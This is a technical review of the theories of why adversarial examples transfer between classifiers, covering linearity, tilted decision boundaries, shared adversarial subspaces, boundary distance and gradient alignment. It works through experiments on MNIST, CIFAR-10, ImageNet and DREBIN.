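Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the clean score w·x, which the attacker's shift ε·m·n has to overcome, also grows with n. To check, they enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, added slight noise, and trained a linear SVM at each size. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. To make them misclassify 99% of the digits, Tanay and Griffin needed perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. That is an RMS change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so having fifty times as many pixels gave the attacker no advantage.

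The objection is right for enlarged digits, because the new pixels repeat what their neighbours contribute and the clean score grows in proportion to n. If the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, the score grows only as √n and the attacker does gain from a larger n. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) describes this second case. For most inputs of length √n, a linear score is about equal in size to the length of the weight vector, and a perturbation of length about 1 can reverse its sign. As n grows, that perturbation shrinks towards zero relative to the input's length.

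Tanay and Griffin also constructed a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image was 100 × 100 pixels. The left half was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learned to ignore the left half and give the pixels in the right half equal weight. Moving an image from the black class along the gradient turns its right half grey and then white, at which point it belongs to the other class. So a classifier can be linear and have thousands of inputs without having adversarial examples.

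Their third point was that adversarial examples for linear models on MNIST look different from those for deep networks. The perturbations that fool a linear model are easy to see and roughly resemble the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7. The ones that fooled GoogLeNet on ImageNet were imperceptible and looked like noise.

These objections weaken the explanation of why adversarial examples transfer less than the explanation of why they exist, because the factor 2p − 1 does not depend on n. However large a perturbation has to be to fool one linear model, it will have a similar effect on another with similar weights.

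### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin proposed replacing the linear explanation with one based on where the decision boundary lies. Natural images fill only a small part of the space of all possible pixel values, and they vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Training determines how the boundary divides the images but barely constrains how it continues in directions where the images hardly vary.

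Suppose each input has two coordinates, u and v. One class sits at u = 1, the other at u = −1, and v is always 0. A classifier with score u separates the classes, and an attacker has to move an input a distance of 1 to reach the boundary. A classifier with score u + 10v gives every input the same score as the first classifier does, because v is 0. But its boundary is tilted, so the attacker can reach it by moving an input about 0.1, almost entirely along v.

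Tanay and Griffin measured tilt by the angle between a classifier's weight vector and that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which picks the class whose average image is closer. They showed that tilting can leave accuracy almost unchanged. If the data's variance is a million times smaller along one direction than along another, tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the classification of only 0.2% of inputs.

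They then trained linear SVMs on the MNIST 3s and 7s with seven strengths of regularization, a penalty that discourages large weights. The angle ranged from 4° under the strongest penalty to 83° under the weakest. The most tilted SVMs overfitted, matching their training images almost perfectly but doing worse on new ones, and small noise-like perturbations fooled them. Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks have a non-linear version of the same problem.

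They tested these attacks only on the classifiers used to compute them, so their experiments don't show whether the examples transfer. If the tilt comes from overfitting, two models trained on separate images should tilt in different directions and share few adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues found less transfer between networks trained on different halves of MNIST than between networks trained on the same half. Overfitting might explain that drop, but it can't easily explain the remaining transfer, which still caused far more errors than random noise did.

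Models could still tilt the same way if the data determine the direction. Tanay and Griffin found an example when they rescaled each pixel by how much it varies, a common preparation step. The SVM became slightly more accurate but tilted by about 86°. Its weights were concentrated on a few pixels near the edge of the image, where there is rarely any ink. Any two models trained on digits prepared this way would probably put too much weight on the same pixels.

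Tilting also can't fully explain why adversarial examples exist. On this view, they lie off the surface near which natural images cluster, but *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites work by Stutz and colleagues (2019) that also found them on that surface.

### Counting the linear pieces

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, used this to test the linear explanation without approximation. A ReLU switches on or off where its input crosses zero, so they could find every switch along a straight line by solving one simple equation per unit, layer by layer.

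They drew a line from each test image to its FGSM version, and another to a randomly perturbed version the same distance away. The FGSM lines passed through many regions, and usually through more than the random lines did. If the networks were strictly linear around each image, neither line would have left the region it started in. In one set of results for normally trained networks, the FGSM line crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions as the random line, though for about a quarter of the images it crossed no more.

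Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledged that the argument doesn't need strict linearity. A network could cross many regions and still be nearly linear if its gradient barely changed from one to the next. They therefore compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradients further along the FGSM line. They found an average error of more than 250% and concluded that they had falsified the assumption behind the linear explanation. They also found that networks trained to resist attack crossed up to five times fewer regions, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that networks are fragile because they are too linear.

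The result does refute strict local linearity. It says less about transfer, which depends on how the target's score changes between the clean and the altered input. For a target with score g, that change is

g(x + η) − g(x) = average of ∇g·η along the line from x to x + η

Only the component of the gradient along η matters. If the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (1, 2.5), the change is 250% of its original length, but the slope in the first direction stays the same. With hundreds or thousands of dimensions, a gradient can change a lot without affecting the slope along one line. Sotoudeh and Thakur measured the change in the whole gradient of the network under attack, but transfer depends on the slope along η in a second network.

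A network made of many linear pieces can still be close to linear over the small distance of an adversarial perturbation. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) proves this for deep ReLU networks with random weights, even though their gradients can change abruptly. Montanari and Wu proved that a step along the gradient fools such networks at any width, and their proof needs the network to be nearly linear only along that step.

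These proofs apply to untrained networks, and they explain why a single network is easy to fool but not why adversarial examples transfer. Montanari and Wu showed that the gradient of a random two-layer network is close to a random vector. Two such networks with independent weights would therefore have gradients nearly at right angles, and adversarial examples for one would barely change the other's output. For adversarial examples to transfer, the two networks must have learned something in common.

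### Making the surrogate more linear

If targets share a roughly linear component, an attacker should do better with a surrogate whose non-linear details are removed. Guo, Li and Chen tested this in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2020), using CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They removed all the ReLUs from the last two blocks of a VGG-19 network and attacked three networks with different architectures (a wide ResNet, a ResNeXt and a DenseNet) with ε = 0.03. The table gives success rates averaged over the three targets.

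| Surrogate | FGSM | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original VGG-19 | 40.6% | 63.7% |
| ReLUs removed | 29.0% | 76.4% |
| ReLUs removed, then retrained for the best number of rounds | 56.2% | 91.5% |
| ReLUs kept, but ignored when computing the gradient | 57.1% | 91.2% |

Removing the ReLUs lowered the surrogate's accuracy, which probably explains why FGSM did worse at first. A short retraining restored much of the accuracy and raised both success rates well above those of the original network. For the last row, Guo and colleagues avoided the loss of accuracy by keeping the ReLUs when the network made its predictions and skipping them only when working backwards through the layers to find the gradient. Removing more ReLUs eventually stopped helping, because a surrogate that predicts badly has gradients unlike the target's.

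Guo and colleagues considered the hypothesis partially verified. Their experiment is more direct evidence than the wrong-class test because they changed the linearity of one surrogate and saw transfer change with it. But removing ReLUs probably also makes the surrogate's gradient smoother, and the experiment can't show whether transfer changed for that reason or because the surrogate more closely matched a linear classifier that all the networks share.

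The hypothesis fits large photographs less well. If ImageNet networks all resembled one linear classifier, their input gradients should point in similar directions, but Liu and colleagues found them nearly at right angles. For a 224 × 224 colour image and models with weights of equal size, a cosine of 0.05 would still let a perturbation made on the surrogate shift the target's score about 19 times as much as random noise of the same size. But that is only a twentieth of the shift on the surrogate, so the perturbation would have to carry the image far past the surrogate's boundary to reach the target's, unless the target's boundary were much closer.

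## The view that models place their class boundaries close together

An adversarial example transfers when it crosses the target model's decision boundary, regardless of the direction of the target's gradient at the clean input. Two models could therefore share adversarial examples because their boundaries lie at similar distances from most inputs, even if their weights have little in common. Liu and colleagues offered this as a partial explanation of transfer on ImageNet, where they had found that different models' gradients barely aligned.

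### Perpendicular gradients and matching boundaries

Liu and colleagues computed the input gradients of their five networks at each test photograph and averaged the cosine between the gradients for each pair of networks. The average was 0.03 or 0.04 between two ResNets, 0.02 between VGG-16 and any other network, and 0.01 between GoogLeNet and any ResNet. These values are tiny, though higher than chance would give in so many dimensions. They concluded that the gradients are nearly perpendicular for most photographs. An average can't quite establish that, because large positive and negative cosines would cancel, but it rules out strong agreement in general.

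If the networks were exactly linear near each photograph, gradients like these would make transfer very hard. But when Liu and colleagues took a single step along one network's gradient, with an RMS size of about 23.5 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, the other networks misclassified 75% to 93% of the resulting images. Random noise of the same size caused far fewer errors.

To see where the boundaries lay, they mapped a flat slice of image space around x, a photograph of an anemone fish. The slice extended in two perpendicular directions, VGG-16's input gradient δ₁ and a random direction δ₂. Each point (u, v) on the map stands for the image x + uδ₁ + vδ₂, and its colour shows the label a network gave that image. They made one map for each of the five networks, using the same two directions.

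On every map, the network gave the correct label only in a patch around the original photograph, and the five patches had very similar outlines. The patches were narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. Moving the image a short distance along that gradient therefore made the other four networks mislabel it too, even though their own gradients pointed in other directions.

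The patches were also narrow in the opposite direction. Moving backwards along the gradient initially makes VGG-16 more confident of the correct label, but it still reached the boundary much sooner than moving in the random direction. Liu and colleagues attributed this to the gradient changing a lot as the image moves. If so, the gradient at the clean photograph is a poor guide to what happens at the boundary, and a low cosine between the models' gradients at the photograph doesn't mean their boundaries are far apart.

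*Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information* (2023) supports this view. It reports that different models' gradients are more similar at points on the decision boundary than at the original image. Its attack averages the surrogate's gradients over a set of boundary points, which raised success rates by 5.6% against normally trained image networks and 14.9% against defended ones. This gain is weaker evidence than the gradient comparison, because averaging over several points might help even if the points were not on the boundary.

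Just beyond the boundary, the networks' wrong labels partly matched. Along VGG-16's gradient, the predictions of all three ResNets first changed to "orange". Further out, the labels differed, even among the ResNets. Each network's map contained at most 21 of the 1,000 possible labels, which helps explain why a targeted single-step gradient attack almost always fails.

VGG-16's patch also had a small hole, where VGG-16 misclassified the image and the other networks classified it correctly. Liu and colleagues suggested that such holes may explain why very small adversarial perturbations exist but rarely transfer. An attack that stops at the first error can end up in a hole that only the surrogate has, while a larger perturbation leaves the region that all the networks classify correctly. Pockets like those Szegedy and colleagues imagined could therefore exist alongside a shared outer boundary.

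All of this comes from one photograph and one slice, and Liu and colleagues judged the match by eye. They also searched more photographs, along one line each, for the shortest step along VGG-16's gradient that fooled both VGG-16 and ResNet-152. Every photograph had such a step, but some needed an RMS size of up to about 81, which is very visible. They had to test step sizes in small increments because a line can leave the adversarial region and enter it again further on.

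A second slice through the same photograph suggests why attacking several networks together helps targeted attacks. Its main direction ran from the photograph to a targeted adversarial image computed on the four networks other than ResNet-101. The regions where those four networks gave the chosen label lined up well. ResNet-101 also gave that label in a much smaller region with almost the same centre.

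### Counting the shared directions

A slice covers only two directions. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know how many independent directions lead from an input to an adversarial example, and how many of those also fool a second model. They searched for perturbations at right angles to one another, so that none repeats part of another.

Suppose the surrogate errs once its loss has risen by γ, and a perturbation may have an ℓ2 length of at most ε. If the loss rises in a straight line, a perturbation of length ε succeeds when its cosine with the input gradient is at least

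α = γ / (ε‖∇ₓJ‖)

(The paper prints this fraction upside down.) For an input with d values, the largest possible number of perpendicular directions that all have a cosine of at least α is

k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, d)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The limit follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The squares of the gradient's cosines with a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, and each square is at least α², so there can't be more than 1/α² of them. With α = 0.2, the limit is 25. Doubling the budget halves α and so allows four times as many directions.

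An attacker can reach the limit by choosing perpendicular directions that all make the same angle with the gradient. If an image has four pixels and its gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1), each single-pixel direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the gradient. When α is 0.5, brightening any one of the pixels is enough, which gives four perpendicular attacks. For a real network, Tramèr and colleagues didn't know γ in advance, so they tried several values and kept the one for which the most perturbations actually fooled the surrogate.

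They ran the search on MNIST with ε = 5, an RMS change of about 0.18 per pixel, which is roughly three times the size of the smallest perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues had found for small networks. They used a pair of fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, and a pair of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The table gives averages per digit. Its last column is for random perturbations of length 5 within the space that the directions span.

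| Networks | Directions that fool the surrogate | Directions that also fool the target | Random perturbations that fool the surrogate / target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% / 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% / 63% |

The two fully connected networks shared more than half of the directions, but the convolutional ones shared only about 15%. Convolutional networks were the standard choice for images, so the figure the paper emphasizes, about 25 shared dimensions, probably overstates how much most image classifiers had in common.

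Tramèr and colleagues reasoned that larger adversarial regions are more likely to overlap, but size alone can't explain why 25 of 44 directions transferred in their result. Two flat 44-dimensional spaces placed at random in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image have no direction in common, and projecting a typical vector from one onto the other leaves only about a quarter of its length. The two networks must therefore have learned something similar.

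In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the count of 44 directions. After adding a perturbation, Tramèr and colleagues clipped any pixel that had become darker than black or brighter than white. Most MNIST pixels are already close to one of those limits, so clipping removes part of the perturbation and changes its direction. In the 100 digits that Paiton and colleagues checked, no two clipped perturbations for the same digit were exactly perpendicular, so some of the 44 directions partly repeat others.

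They designed a search that keeps both the pixels valid and the directions perpendicular. It finds the nearest point on the boundary, then the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. On MNIST, it found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the digits. But several independent directions do exist. With perturbations of length 4, an ordinary network classified only 4% of digits correctly along the fourth direction and 15% along the fifth.

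The search found more directions in colour photographs. For all 100 CIFAR-10 images tested, it reached 50 directions, the limit Paiton and colleagues had set. A perturbation of length 0.25, about 0.0045 per pixel value, cut an ordinary network's accuracy to 2% along the first direction and to 10% even along the tenth. The distance to the boundary also grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, which they took as evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets.

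Paiton and colleagues measured each network separately. Two ordinary networks of different design had boundaries at similar distances, but they didn't test whether a direction that fooled one network also fooled the other. Their results make it more credible that adversarial regions are large on realistic images, but don't show how much of such a region two models share.

Tramèr and colleagues also ran an experiment that the clipping problem doesn't affect. It used DREBIN, a collection of Android apps labelled malicious or harmless. They described each app by 1,000 yes-or-no features and divided the most influential ones into separate groups of up to ten. Perturbations that change different features are perpendicular no matter how the values are clipped. On average, 42 such perturbations fooled the surrogate, and 22 of those also fooled the target. Changing ten random features caused no more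 errors than changing none. Tramèr and colleagues did not check that every altered app would still work like the original.

### The distance between two boundaries

If two models share so many directions, their boundaries ought to lie close together. Tramèr and colleagues measured this on MNIST and DREBIN for logistic regression, an SVM and a neural network. Mapping a whole boundary in hundreds of dimensions is impractical, so they moved away from each test input x in three directions:

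- towards the nearest test input of another class
- towards an adversarial example computed on the surrogate
- towards a random input that the surrogate assigns to another class

Write D(f, x) for the distance from x at which model f first changes its answer along the chosen direction. The distance between the boundaries of the surrogate f and the target g is then

|D(f, x) − D(g, x)|

They found each D by moving the input in steps of 0.05. For most pairs of models and in all three directions, the two boundaries were closer to each other than the input was to the surrogate's boundary. For logistic regression on MNIST, for example, the boundary was about 4 from the input in the direction of another class, and the other models' boundaries were on average less than 1 from that boundary.

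The closeness towards another class is expected, because two accurate models must both switch their answer at similar points between a 3 and a 7. Accuracy doesn't constrain the boundary this way in adversarial or random directions, where few or no real digits lie, so closeness there is much better evidence that the models have learned something in common.

For two neural networks on MNIST, the average distance in the adversarial direction was 1.64 from an input to the surrogate's boundary and 0.32 between the two models' boundaries. If an input had exactly these distances and the target's boundary were the further one, at 1.96, a perturbation of length 1.7 would fool only the surrogate, and one of length 2 would fool both. The attack's budget was 5, which would carry the input far past both boundaries even if they were 0.63 apart, the average when the target was adversarially trained.

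These distances fit the earlier experiments by Szegedy and colleagues well. A length of 1.64 is an RMS change of 0.059. The smallest perturbations that fooled their small network were almost the same size, and they seldom transferred. Perturbations stretched to a length of 2.8 transferred much better, but less often between networks trained on different images, presumably because the boundaries of those networks were further apart.

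Perturbations transferred far less often without the overshoot. In a different attack, Tramèr and colleagues searched for adversarial examples only in the region around each digit where the surrogate is exactly linear. They found some for 93% of digits, but only 17% of the perturbations transferred, compared with 95% for a single gradient step. For 70% of digits, none of the perturbations that fooled the surrogate fooled the target.

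One result didn't fit this view, because the distances between boundaries in the adversarial direction were much larger when the SVM was the surrogate. Tramèr and colleagues thought this was probably because their SVM used a separate classifier to distinguish each digit from all the rest, which changes how an attacker computes the perturbation. If so, the distance between two boundaries depends partly on how the attacker chooses the direction.

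### Objections to boundary similarity

*Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) applies a simple version of the argument to linear boundaries. The argument is that the smallest successful perturbation puts the input exactly on the surrogate's boundary. If the target has a similar boundary, the input also lies on that one, so the attack transfers. This holds only if the boundaries are identical or the perturbation overshoots the surrogate's boundary. An input exactly on one boundary may fall on either side of another that is merely similar, and the smallest perturbations did transfer badly.

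*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* describes two further objections. The first is that models with similar boundaries should give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. The second is that similarity is symmetrical, whereas transfer is often stronger in one direction than the other.

Both objections are compatible with the narrower claim that the boundaries around the correct class are close together. A perturbed image can leave the correct class at the same distance in two models but enter a different wrong class in each, as often happened with the ImageNet networks. Transfer can be asymmetric because swapping the surrogate and the target also changes the direction of the perturbation, and the boundaries may be further apart along the new direction. A surrogate that is harder to fool also tends to produce larger perturbations, which transfer better.

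*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* argues that decision boundaries alone determine transfer when we consider a single input and a single adversarial example instead of overall similarity. This claim is true almost by definition, because a model misclassifies an altered input exactly when the input is on the wrong side of its boundary. The claim doesn't explain why separately trained models put their boundaries in similar places.

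### A shift that fools every accurate linear model

Models may place their boundaries close together because any model accurate enough to be useful has to put its boundary near the same place. Tramèr and colleagues examined a strong hypothesis of this kind, that adversarial examples computed on one model will transfer to another if both models have low error on a task and are easy to fool. If this were always true, no model could resist transferred attacks without also resisting white-box ones.

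They first looked for conditions under which a similar claim holds. Their perturbation uses no model and shifts each input in the direction from the average of its own class to the average of the other class. For example, to make a 3 look like a 7, an attacker subtracts a little of the average 3 and adds a little of the average 7.

Take two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, with averages μ₊ and μ₋, and let δ = (μ₊ − μ₋)/2. A linear classifier has a score f(x) = w·x + b, and its sign gives the class. If the classifier makes no errors, the average size of its score is

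½(w·μ₊ + b) − ½(w·μ₋ + b) = w·δ

Moving an input a distance t along δ, towards the other class, shifts its score towards zero by t(w·δ)/‖δ‖. An input with score f(x) therefore reaches the boundary after a distance of |f(x)|·‖δ‖/(w·δ). Since |f(x)| averages w·δ, the average distance is ‖δ‖.

The weights cancel out, so all linear classifiers that make no errors on a task have the same average distance to their boundaries in this direction, which depends only on the data. If the class averages are close together, one small shift will make all of these classifiers misclassify many inputs. A classifier that makes some errors can have a greater average distance, by an amount that depends on the error rate and the cosine between w and δ.

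Tramèr and colleagues extended this result, which builds on earlier work by Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues, to models that first convert the input into features φ(x) and then apply a linear classifier to them. A neural network has this form, with its last layer as the linear classifier. So does a quadratic classifier, whose features are products of pairs of pixels. Let δ_φ be half the difference between the two classes' average features, and let Δ be the cosine between w and δ_φ. Shifting the pixels changes the features by

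a·δ_φ + c·δ_φ^⊥

where δ_φ^⊥ is perpendicular to δ_φ and has the same length. Their theorem requires Δ to be much larger than the error rate, and the shift to satisfy

average of (−y·a) ≥ 1 + ((1 − Δ)/Δ) · average of |c|

The shifted inputs then fool the model with a probability above zero. On average, moving by 1 towards the other class reaches the boundary. The rest is a margin in case the sideways movement c works against the attacker.

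The proof gets that margin wrong because it assumes that the cosine between w and the sideways direction is at most 1 − Δ. If w points along (1, 1) and the two directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both cosines are 0.71, well above the assumed limit of 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. The correct limit is √(1 − Δ²), which makes the condition harder to satisfy. Even without this mistake, the theorem's conclusion was weak, so the measured accuracies are better evidence.

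In their measurements on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues shifted each 3 and 7 by a length of 4. Some of the shifted images showed a faint trace of the other digit, but people could still read them easily.

| Model | Accuracy, clean digits | Accuracy, shifted digits | Δ | Satisfies the printed condition on the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | yes |
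| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | no |

The same shift reduced three very different models to roughly 50% accuracy or worse, even though the attacker had no surrogate. The convolutional network was the most robust because its features didn't preserve the direction of the shift well enough, although its weights were the most closely aligned with the difference between the class averages.

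The shift also worked on all ten digits. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, it lowered accuracy to between 2% for the linear model and 66% for the convolutional network. On DREBIN, changing an average of fewer than ten features per app reduced accuracy from over 94% to 65% for the linear model and 72% for the neural network.

Much of this may not carry over to larger images. On MNIST, a linear classifier of raw pixels is accurate, so the class averages contain most of the information needed to classify a digit. Photographs of one ImageNet class vary so much in position, colour and background that their average contains very little. The shift was also least effective against the convolutional network, which is the model most like those used on photographs.

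### The XOR counterexample

Tramèr and colleagues changed the data to show that the hypothesis isn't true in general. On unaltered images of 3s and 7s, a linear and a quadratic model each had over 98% accuracy, and more than 60% of adversarial examples with perturbations of length 4 transferred between them. They then altered two pixels near the centre of every image, allowing negative as well as positive values. The two pixels had the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3, which is an exclusive or (XOR) pattern.

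Call the two pixels p and q, and suppose that each is either 1 or −1.

| Digit | p | q | Product pq |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

If the two versions of each digit are equally common, p and q both average zero in each class. A linear model can't use them, because any weights it gives them raise the score of one version of each digit and lower the score of the other by the same amount. The linear model still has to classify the digits by their shape. A quadratic model can weight the product pq, which identifies the digit perfectly.

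Both models were still easy to fool, but by different attacks. An ordinary gradient attack fooled the linear model but did not change the product pq, so the quadratic model still gave the right answer. To fool the quadratic model, an attacker only has to reverse the sign of one of the two pixels. (The paper describes flipping the sign of the two pixels, but flipping both would leave their product unchanged.) The linear model gives these pixels little or no weight, so its output hardly changes.

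Neither model's adversarial examples transferred to the other, although both models were accurate and fragile. A single perturbation can fool both, but the attacker has to combine the two separate attacks. An attacker with only one of the models as a surrogate would have no reason to find that perturbation.

The counterexample works only because one model can't represent a pattern that the other relies on. Two deep networks trained on the same altered digits could both learn the product, and reversing the sign of one pixel would probably fool them both. Tramèr and colleagues also considered two models trained on separate halves of the input features. Attacks computed on either model would fail on the other, but the researchers expected attacks computed on a third model that used all the features to transfer to both. They left open whether any real dataset leads accurate models to learn such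 different patterns.

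## The view that transfer depends on how well gradients align

An attack on a surrogate moves the input in one direction, so whether it transfers depends on how the target responds along that direction, regardless of how the two models' boundaries compare elsewhere. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) derived how much a small step computed on the surrogate raises the target's loss. Their result includes the cosine between the two models' input gradients and is the clearest statement of the view that adversarial examples transfer when gradients align.

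### What a step computed on the surrogate does to the target

At the clean input, the surrogate's input gradient is s, the target's is t, and the angle between them is θ. The attacker can perturb the input by at most ε in ℓ2 norm.

1. Near the clean input, the surrogate's loss is roughly linear. The perturbation that raises it most is a step of length ε straight along s, which is η = ε·s/‖s‖.
2. Any small perturbation η changes the target's loss by about η·t.
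3. Substituting the attacker's η gives ε·(s·t)/‖s‖, which equals ε·cos θ·‖t‖.

The size of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so only its direction matters. A white-box attacker would step along the target's gradient t instead and raise the loss by ε·‖t‖. The transferred step raises the loss by cos θ times that amount, where θ is the angle between the two gradients.

Suppose ε = 2, ‖t‖ = 3 and cos θ = 0.4, an angle of about 66°. The transferred attack raises the target's loss by 2.4, and the white-box attack raises it by 6. An attacker with only a surrogate would need a budget of ε = 5 to match the white-box attack.

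The ratio is slightly different for FGSM, which has an ℓ∞ budget. It is the sum of the absolute values of t's entries where the two gradients have the same sign, minus the sum where the signs differ, divided by the sum over all entries. For the two four-pixel toy targets, this gives 9/9 = 1 and 3/7 = 0.43, compared with cosines of 0.88 and 0.47. If all of t's entries are the same size, the ratio becomes 2p − 1, the same factor as in the view that models learn similar linear weights.

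### When the target's gradient changes along the way

The formula treats the target as linear over the whole step. To see how far wrong it can be, let β be a bound on how fast the target's gradient changes, so that moving the input a distance r changes the gradient by at most βr. *TRS* calls such a model β-smooth. After a distance r, the slope of the target's loss along the step is at least ‖t‖·cos θ − βr. Adding up the slope from r = 0 to r = ε shows that the loss rises by at least

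ε·cos θ·‖t‖ − βε²/2

With β = 0.5, the correction is 1, so the transferred attack raises the loss by at least 1.4, and by as much as 3.4 if the gradient changes in the attacker's favour. With the same correction, the white-box step raises the loss by between 5 and 7. The true ratio of the two increases could therefore be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.68, although the cosine is 0.4.

The correction grows with the square of the budget ε. Doubling ε to 4 doubles the first term to 4.8 but quadruples the correction to 4, so the guaranteed rise falls to 0.8. Larger perturbations usually transfer better in practice, but the formula becomes less reliable as they grow.

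Because of curvature, attacks can also transfer when the models' gradients are perpendicular. If cos θ = 0, the first term disappears, but the loss could still rise by up to βε²/2. With β = 3 and ε = 2 that is 6, as much as the formula gives for a white-box attack. *TRS* gives upper and lower bounds on the probability of transfer. Both bounds rise with the cosine between the models' gradients, and they move closer together as β shrinks, so low alignment guarantees a low probability of transfer only when the models are smooth. In a ReLU network the gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so strictly no finite β exists. For such networks the bounds suggest which factors affect transfer, but they can't be used to calculate a transfer rate.

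### Three quantities

Demontis and colleagues proposed measuring three things.

The size of the target's input gradients, ‖t‖, determines how much damage an attack can do, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. Regularization usually makes these gradients smaller. But gradient sizes can be compared only between models of the same kind. For example, doubling all the weights of a linear classifier doubles its gradient without moving its decision boundary.

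Gradient alignment, cos θ, is the share of that damage that remains when the attack is crafted on a surrogate instead of the target. Because it depends on both models, we can use it to rank different surrogates for the same target.

The variability of the surrogate's loss is the variance of the loss at a given input when the surrogate is retrained on different samples of data:

V = (mean of the squared losses) − (mean loss)²

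If two training samples give losses of 0.2 and 0.6 on the same image, V is 0.04. If they give 0.39 and 0.41, it is 0.0001.

Demontis and colleagues added V, which does not appear in the formula for the loss increase, because a complex surrogate is not linear near the input. Its loss has many bumps, and an iterative attack climbs the nearest one and stops. Many of these bumps come from accidents of the training sample, so even a model of the same design trained on other data has them in different places. A simpler surrogate has a smoother loss, so the attack keeps going in a direction that also raises the loss of other models. This is their main explanation of why simpler surrogates do better. V measures the bumpiness only indirectly, because the loss at one input can be stable even when the bumps around it change.

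### Eights and nines

They tested these ideas on MNIST images of the digits 8 and 9. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 different ones, made no queries to the target, and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data. There were five kinds of surrogate:

- linear SVMs
- logistic regressions
- ridge classifiers, which are linear models fitted by least squares with a penalty on large weights
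- SVMs with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which gives them a curved boundary
- neural networks with two hidden layers of 50 units

Each kind of model had a weakly and a strongly regularized version, with similar accuracy on clean digits. The targets were the same ten models and two random forests, each of which takes a vote among 30 decision trees.

The attack raised the surrogate's score for the wrong class as much as possible within a fixed limit on the perturbation's ℓ2 norm. In the early experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, strongly regularized models had also made good surrogates, but their perturbations were larger than those from other models. Using the same limit for every surrogate removes most of that advantage.

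For each kind of model, the table gives the model's own error under a white-box attack at ε = 1 and the average error of all twelve targets on images made to fool that model at ε = 2. The average covers every altered image, including the 1% to 3% that the targets misclassified when clean.

| Kind of model | Own error, weakly regularized | Own error, strongly regularized | Targets' error, weakly regularized surrogate | Targets' error, strongly regularized surrogate |
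|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 96% | 19% | 22% | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 89% | 60% | 31% | 51% |
| Ridge | 100% | 83% | 21% | 43% |
| RBF SVM | 17% | 10% | 57% | 68% |
| Neural network | 31% | 21% | 56% | 66% |

Stronger regularization made every kind of model both harder to fool and more useful to an attacker as a surrogate.

A strongly regularized surrogate could even work better than one that copied the target's design. At ε = 2, a weakly regularized linear SVM misclassified only 27% of the adversarial images made using another weakly regularized SVM, but 80% of those made using a strongly regularized one. The weakly regularized SVM was also a better surrogate when it had less training data. When Demontis and colleagues gave it only a fifth of the training images, the targets' average error rose from 22% to 41%. One possible reason is that an SVM's training objective adds up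 the errors on all images, so a fixed penalty on large weights counts for less as the training set grows.

These results also help explain why transfer can be much stronger in one direction than the other. At ε = 1, images made for the strongly regularized SVM fooled the weakly regularized one 28% of the time, while the reverse attack produced an error of only 5%. Alignment was about the same in both directions (0.32 and 0.35), as expected, because an angle doesn't depend on which model is the surrogate. But the weakly regularized SVM was much easier to fool, with a white-box error of 96%, compared with 19% for the strongly regularized one.

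### Why the simpler surrogates align better

Regularization improved the linear SVM more than it improved any other surrogate. Bumps in the loss can't explain this, because the loss in this attack is the score for the wrong class, and a linear score has no bumps. The linear SVM's improvement must therefore come from gradient alignment.

The measured alignments fit a simple model, which the paper does not propose, in which each gradient combines a direction shared by all models of its kind with noise that depends on the training sample. Noise from separate samples is nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions. If one model's gradient has a cosine of a with the shared direction and another's has a cosine of b, the cosine between the two gradients is therefore about ab. The alignment between a weakly and a strongly regularized model should then be the geometric mean of the alignment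 between two weakly regularized models and the alignment between two strongly regularized ones.

| Kind of model | Two weak | Two strong | One of each, measured in both directions | One of each, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Logistic regression | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.37, 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Ridge | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.29 |
| RBF SVM | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.76 |
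| Neural network | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.72 |

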